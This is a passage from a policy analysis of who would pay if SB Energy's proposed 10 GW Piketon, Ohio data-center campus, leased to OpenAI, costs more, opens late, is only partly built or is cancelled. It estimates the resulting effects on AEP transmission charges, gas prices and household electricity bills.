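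A joint study would show earlier whether the campus and its plants were likely to be ready at the same time, but it would not by itself make the campus wait for the plants. If FERC approves PJM's proposal without requiring the campus to wait, Ohio customers will depend on PUCO or on SB Energy's contract to keep the campus from growing faster than its power supply.

### Energy prices and natural gas

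The campus would come closer to supplying its own energy than its own capacity, because nearly all of the plants should be able to run in most hours. Whether they run depends on their cost, and simple turbines are expensive to operate. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), fuel would cost $40 per megawatt-hour for a turbine that burns 10 MMBtu to produce it, compared with $26 for an efficient plant that burns 6.5 MMBtu.

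If the market price on a mild night were $30, the owner of the simple turbines would do better to leave them off and let the campus buy power from other plants. The campus's demand would then push the price up for everyone until it reached about $40, when the turbines would start and could meet further demand at about the same cost. The Piketon plants would thus limit the increase, and more efficient plants would limit it further. An average increase of $5 per megawatt-hour over the year would cost a typical AEP Ohio household about $4.40 a month.

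The plants would also compete with other customers for gas. At full output they would burn the 1.5 billion to 2.4 billion cubic feet a day estimated earlier. That is about 4 to 7 percent of the roughly 35 billion cubic feet a day that the Appalachian gas fields of Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia produced in 2024. Gas from these fields has often sold for less than the national benchmark price because pipeline space to carry it elsewhere is limited. A large new buyer nearby could reduce that discount.

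Drilling companies can respond to higher gas prices by producing more, so any increase would probably be largest in the first years and on the coldest days. If gas rose by 10 cents per thousand cubic feet, a home that burns 80,000 cubic feet a year for heating and hot water would pay $8 more a year. The household would also pay more for electricity, because gas plants, which provided 46 percent of the capacity PJM secured for 2028/29, often set the energy price. At a plant that burns 7 MMBtu per megawatt-hour, the same 10 cents adds about 70 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. For an average AEP Ohio household, that would come to about $7 a year if gas plants set the price in every hour.

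SB Energy has made no commitment about gas prices, and one that protected other buyers would be hard to write. The plants' owner could protect itself from rising prices by signing a long-term contract with a producer, but the contract would help Ohio households only if it led the producer to drill wells it would not have drilled otherwise.

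## What happens if the campus costs more, arrives late or is cancelled

If the project goes wrong, the cost of the transmission lines is the one other customers are most likely to pay, because AEP's transmission formula collects it whether or not the campus uses the lines. Under the earlier assumptions, that cost would be $588 million in the first year. The examples below assume that AEP owns the lines and SB Energy owes it a yearly charge, because most of the risk would disappear if SB Energy paid in full in advance.

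### If the lines cost more than $4.2 billion

SB Energy would pay for an overrun if its commitment has no cap. If the commitment is capped at $4.2 billion, AEP can add the excess to the charge that other customers share. FERC presumes that a utility spent its money prudently until someone raises serious doubt, so AEP's shareholders would probably bear only the spending that FERC found wasteful.

The March announcements did not settle whether there is a cap. OpenAI went further in August, saying SB Energy would pay the full cost of the new lines and grid upgrades (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). As the tenant, OpenAI can't bind SB Energy to pay AEP, though it presumably checked with SB Energy first.

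Each 10 percent overrun would add $420 million to AEP's investment and about $59 million to the first year's charge. If customers in the AEP zone had to cover the higher charge, a household responsible for 3 kilowatts of peak demand would pay about 75 cents more a month. AEP's shareholders would earn an extra $21 million in the first year, so AEP has little financial reason to hold the cost down unless the contract or FERC denies it a return on the excess.

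The $4.2 billion figure is an early estimate. Rigzone's *AEP, SoftBank Ink Deal with US DOE for 10 GW Data Center* reports that "initial transmission line route planning" was under way when AEP announced it. Outsiders have little to compare the figure with. Fehrman told investors in July that he had steered his staff away from quoting a cost per mile of line because projects vary too much, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *美國電力 (AEP) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The high-voltage equipment that the Department of Energy described as secured should somewhat reduce the risk of a higher cost, if the orders have fixed prices.

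Local opposition can raise costs as much as engineering does. The New England Clean Energy Connect, a line that carries Canadian hydropower through Maine for customers in Massachusetts, was expected to cost about $950 million, but the cost rose to roughly $1.5 billion after opponents delayed it with a referendum and lawsuits. The developer had agreed to a fixed price, but Massachusetts changed its law so that electricity customers could pay part of the increase. Ohio could also come under pressure to reopen a contract once the lines were half finished. The size of the overrun is a poor guide to Piketon, because that line uses different technology from AEP's.

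### If the data centers open years late

Suppose AEP finished the lines in 2029 but no data center opened until 2032. The lines would cost about $1.74 billion over those three years. If SB Energy paid only for the power it used, other customers would owe all of it.

Minimum charges like those in AEP Ohio's data center tariff would cover only part of the gap, because they start low and rise during the ramp-up period. If a contract for the lines used the tariff's percentages, an empty campus would owe about $960 million over the three years, and the other $780 million would go unpaid.

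When payments start matters more than the percentages. SB Energy would bear the cost of its own delay if payments started on a fixed date, but other customers would bear it if payments started only when the first building took power. SB Energy has good reason to prefer the later start, since OpenAI won't owe rent on any part of the campus until SB Energy has completed that part.

AEP has already had to renegotiate a schedule with a large customer, a technology company that had agreed to buy power from fuel cells in Wyoming. The company asked for more time, and Fehrman said in July that AEP had changed "key protection terms" so that it was "adequately compensated". This is good evidence that AEP charges customers for delay. But the protections he described were for AEP's shareholders, and PUCO would have to ensure that any such payment in Ohio went toward other customers' bills.

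A delay poses less risk to AEP than to its customers. Mihalik said on the same call that delays to some Texas projects would not "diminish the investment opportunity". That is reasonable to tell shareholders, because they earn a return on a line from the time it enters the formula.

### If SB Energy builds only part of the campus

The table shows how much of the first year's $588 million would go unpaid at different levels of use. It assumes SB Energy owes $58.80 a year for each kilowatt, so 10 GW covers the cost exactly. The last two columns apply the tariff's 85 percent minimum to this charge, which would require a special contract.

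| Share of the planned 10 GW in use | Unpaid with no minimum | Monthly cost to a household | Unpaid with an 85% minimum | Monthly cost to a household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | $294 million | $3.70 | $88 million | $1.10 |
| 20% | $470 million | $5.90 | $88 million | $1.10 |
| 0% | $588 million | $7.40 | $88 million | $1.10 |

The household costs are based on the assumption that customers in the AEP zone with a combined peak demand of 20 GW share the unpaid amount. AEP could eliminate the remaining $88 million by charging about $69 per kilowatt, so that the minimum alone would cover the cost of the lines.

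The minimum applies only to reserved capacity, so if SB Energy signed for 5 GW and used all of it, $294 million a year would still go unpaid. To prevent this, SB Energy would have to commit to the whole cost of the lines before AEP started building them, even if it signed for the power in phases.

SB Energy has negotiated the opposite arrangement in its term sheet with Pike County. It would owe most of its payments in place of property tax only for the buildings it completed. If it paid for the lines on the same basis and built eight of the 17 buildings, it would leave about $311 million a year unpaid.

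The project could plausibly stop about halfway, since Nvidia has committed credit support for only the first 4.25 GW of computing. But other customers might then use the spare capacity on the lines. Developers elsewhere in AEP Ohio's territory have to wait until at least late 2031 for power, and some might be willing to move to Piketon. Each gigawatt they took at the same price would recover $59 million a year.

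### If SB Energy defaults or withdraws

The cost of a withdrawal depends mostly on how much AEP has already spent. AEP has had a line of this kind cancelled before. It and another utility company, Allegheny Energy, planned a 765-kilovolt line called PATH from West Virginia to Maryland. PJM dropped the project in 2012 after demand was lower than expected. The developers then asked FERC to let them collect about $121 million from customers for the unbuilt line.

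FERC usually splits the prudent cost of a cancelled project equally between customers and shareholders. But it can grant a utility, in advance, the right to recover all of that cost if the cancellation is beyond the utility's control. If SB Energy withdrew without paying anything after AEP had spent $2.1 billion, other customers would owe about $1.05 billion under the usual policy, or the full $2.1 billion if AEP had the right to full recovery. Under the State Agreement Approach, the bill would fall on Ohio, as it fell on New Jersey's customers when their state cancelled its transmission lines for offshore wind.

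If the customer defaulted after the lines were finished, it would matter who had signed the contract. A bankrupt company can ask the court to let it reject a contract, and the other party must then claim damages alongside the other creditors. AEP might then collect only a fraction of any exit fee or minimum charge. A guarantee from a parent company would help if the parent were still solvent. Cash or a bank letter of credit would be safer, since neither depends on the SoftBank group's finances.

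It is also unclear in Pike County who would owe the money, because the term sheet groups SB Energy with its affiliates, tenants, operators and successors as "the Company".

Collateral on the tariff's terms would run out too early, because it shrinks with each year of payments. If SB Energy owed the full cost of the lines for 12 years, it would owe about $6.45 billion and post half of that, about $3.2 billion, as collateral. The collateral would fall to about $930 million after four years of payments and reach zero during the sixth year. At the end of that year, AEP would still have about $3.6 billion invested in the lines. A contract for the lines would protect customers better if it tied the collateral to AEP's remaining investment.

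### A 12-year contract for lines that last 40 years

If SB Energy's contract were as long as the tariff's, it would end long before AEP had recovered its investment, even if SB Energy made every payment on time. The table uses the same assumption as before, that AEP depreciates the lines over 40 years.

| Length of SB Energy's payments | AEP's investment still to recover | Charge in the following year | Total charges still to come |
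|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years, the tariff's term with the longest ramp-up | $2.9 billion | $478 million | $9.9 billion |
| 20 years, the length of OpenAI's leases | $2.1 billion | $405 million | $6.3 billion |
| 40 years | $0 | None | $0 |

A 12-year contract would cover only about 39 percent of the total charges. SB Energy might well renew it, since a campus that had cost tens of billions of dollars would still need power. But the company would bargain from a strong position, because AEP would have few other customers for lines of that size in Pike County. Households would also have no assurance that SB Energy would still want 10 GW in the 2040s.

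AEP could avoid this problem by recovering the investment faster, over 20 years. Depreciation would then be $210 million a year instead of $105 million, and the first year's charge would rise to about $693 million. At full use, the increase would add only about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. SB Energy would have paid for the lines by the time OpenAI's 20-year lease on the first buildings ended. AEP's shareholders would earn less in total because its money would be invested in the lines for a shorter time.

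### Money, tenants and construction so far

OpenAI is the only tenant to have announced a lease. Its commitment to about 8 GW makes the project more credible than many of the speculative data centers that have applied to AEP Ohio. Forster reported that Nvidia has agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. That is about a third of the cost of the lines, but SB Energy has many other uses for the money.

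A guarantee from SoftBank Group probably could not replace collateral under AEP Ohio's tariff, which requires the guarantor to have a credit rating of at least A-. S&P raised SoftBank's rating to BB+ in May 2024, which is one step below investment grade and four steps below A-. SoftBank has made very large commitments since then, including about $30 billion invested in OpenAI in 2025, so it is unlikely to have reached A- by 2026. Nvidia could probably pass the credit test, but it has not said whether its support for "power" covers the lines.

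The companies behind the campus also depend on one another. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, SB Energy would lose its main income and SoftBank's stake in OpenAI would lose value. SoftBank might therefore be least able to honor a guarantee when AEP needed it. A letter of credit from an unrelated bank would avoid most of this problem.

SoftBank's spending on power equipment is evidence that it is serious about the campus, since few companies would put billions of dollars into a project they did not expect to build. But it later accepted a $3.7 billion loss on orders for such equipment, which suggests it would give up money it had already spent if its plans changed.

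Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony at Piketon on March 20, but construction appears to be at a very early stage:

- In a permit application reported in August, SB Energy said it planned to start construction in October. It had options to buy the private land, a little over 1,000 acres, where the data centers in its filings would go.
- On November 18, Pike County's term sheet still described construction as "expected to begin in 2026".
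- SB Energy and the county had not signed a definitive agreement. The county's outside lawyer told the meeting that no money would come until they did, "and that won't be today", Salley reported.

The expected construction period has also lengthened. In March the Department of Energy expected more than 10,000 construction jobs over four years, while in August OpenAI described a six-year project ending in 2032. The two timelines may not cover exactly the same work, but the longer period makes it more likely that AEP will finish the lines well before the campus needs all of them.

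The county's deal could eventually give the public a better measure of progress. SB Energy would owe local governments $100 million within 30 days of closing the construction financing for each of the first, third and fifth buildings. The payments depend on a new port authority approving a sales tax exemption, but if SB Energy made them, they would show that lenders had put money into the buildings. AEP could use similar milestones to decide when to start each line.

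### AEP's assurances and the unseen contract

AEP argues that its contracts screen out financially weak customers and make the others pay. Mihalik told investors in July that the company's tariffs for large customers provide "strong protections against project delays". He said AEP considers customers' creditworthiness as well as how much power they want, and that well-capitalized technology companies and large industrial firms were behind the vast majority of its projects. He also cited the collateral AEP had collected in Texas, according to Statementdog.

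This is a good argument about AEP's customers in general, but it is weaker for Piketon. Mihalik spoke before AEP counted SB Energy's 10.4 GW as contracted. SB Energy is a developer that relies on a single tenant and on other companies' credit, and the tariff alone would not make it pay for the Piketon lines.

AEP is more cautious in its annual report, where it warns that it "may not be able to recover the costs" of its planned investments, including connections to data centers, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Companies list many unlikely risks in such reports, so the warning is little guide to the odds at Piketon, but it does show that AEP does not regard recovery as automatic.

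If SB Energy stopped paying, regulators would have to decide whether AEP's shareholders or its other customers would bear the losses that the collateral and guarantees did not cover. AEP would have a strong incentive to pass those losses on to customers. A loss of $2.1 billion before tax would equal about 60 percent of its 2026 earnings, which would be about $3.5 billion at the midpoint of its July forecast.

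The Ohio Consumers' Counsel has sought evidence about this risk for other projects. In its July comments to PJM, it asked AEP whether the customer behind a 1,000 MW request in Kentucky had signed a binding agreement or made similar requests elsewhere. It also asked whether AEP had studied what would happen if the demand arrived late, shrank or never came. The office warned about "potentially abandoned infrastructure investments" that existing customers might have to pay for. The comments do not mention Piketon, so they do not show whether the office supports or opposes that deal. Its questions would matter more there, since the campus is ten times the size of the Kentucky request.

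Early outside reaction to the Piketon deal was mixed but did not focus on the missing contract. Ari Peskoe, an energy lawyer at Harvard, told Reuters that utilities had broadly charged households and small businesses for serving data centers. He thought the Ohio arrangement might be at least a partial solution and that "perhaps" it signalled a new approach (Gardner and Kearney, 2026, *Japan's SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power*). In the same article, Neil Waggoner of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, objected to decades of new pollution but did not discuss who would pay for the lines.

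Peskoe's "perhaps" still seems right, because SB Energy's promise could protect ratepayers almost completely or very little, depending on terms that AEP and SB Energy have not published. They may have good commercial reasons to keep the price of power confidential. But the Consumers' Counsel argued in July that utilities can report how firmly a customer has committed without revealing confidential business information. At Piketon, AEP could do this by publishing whether SB Energy's payments have a cap, when they start, how long they last and who guarantees them.
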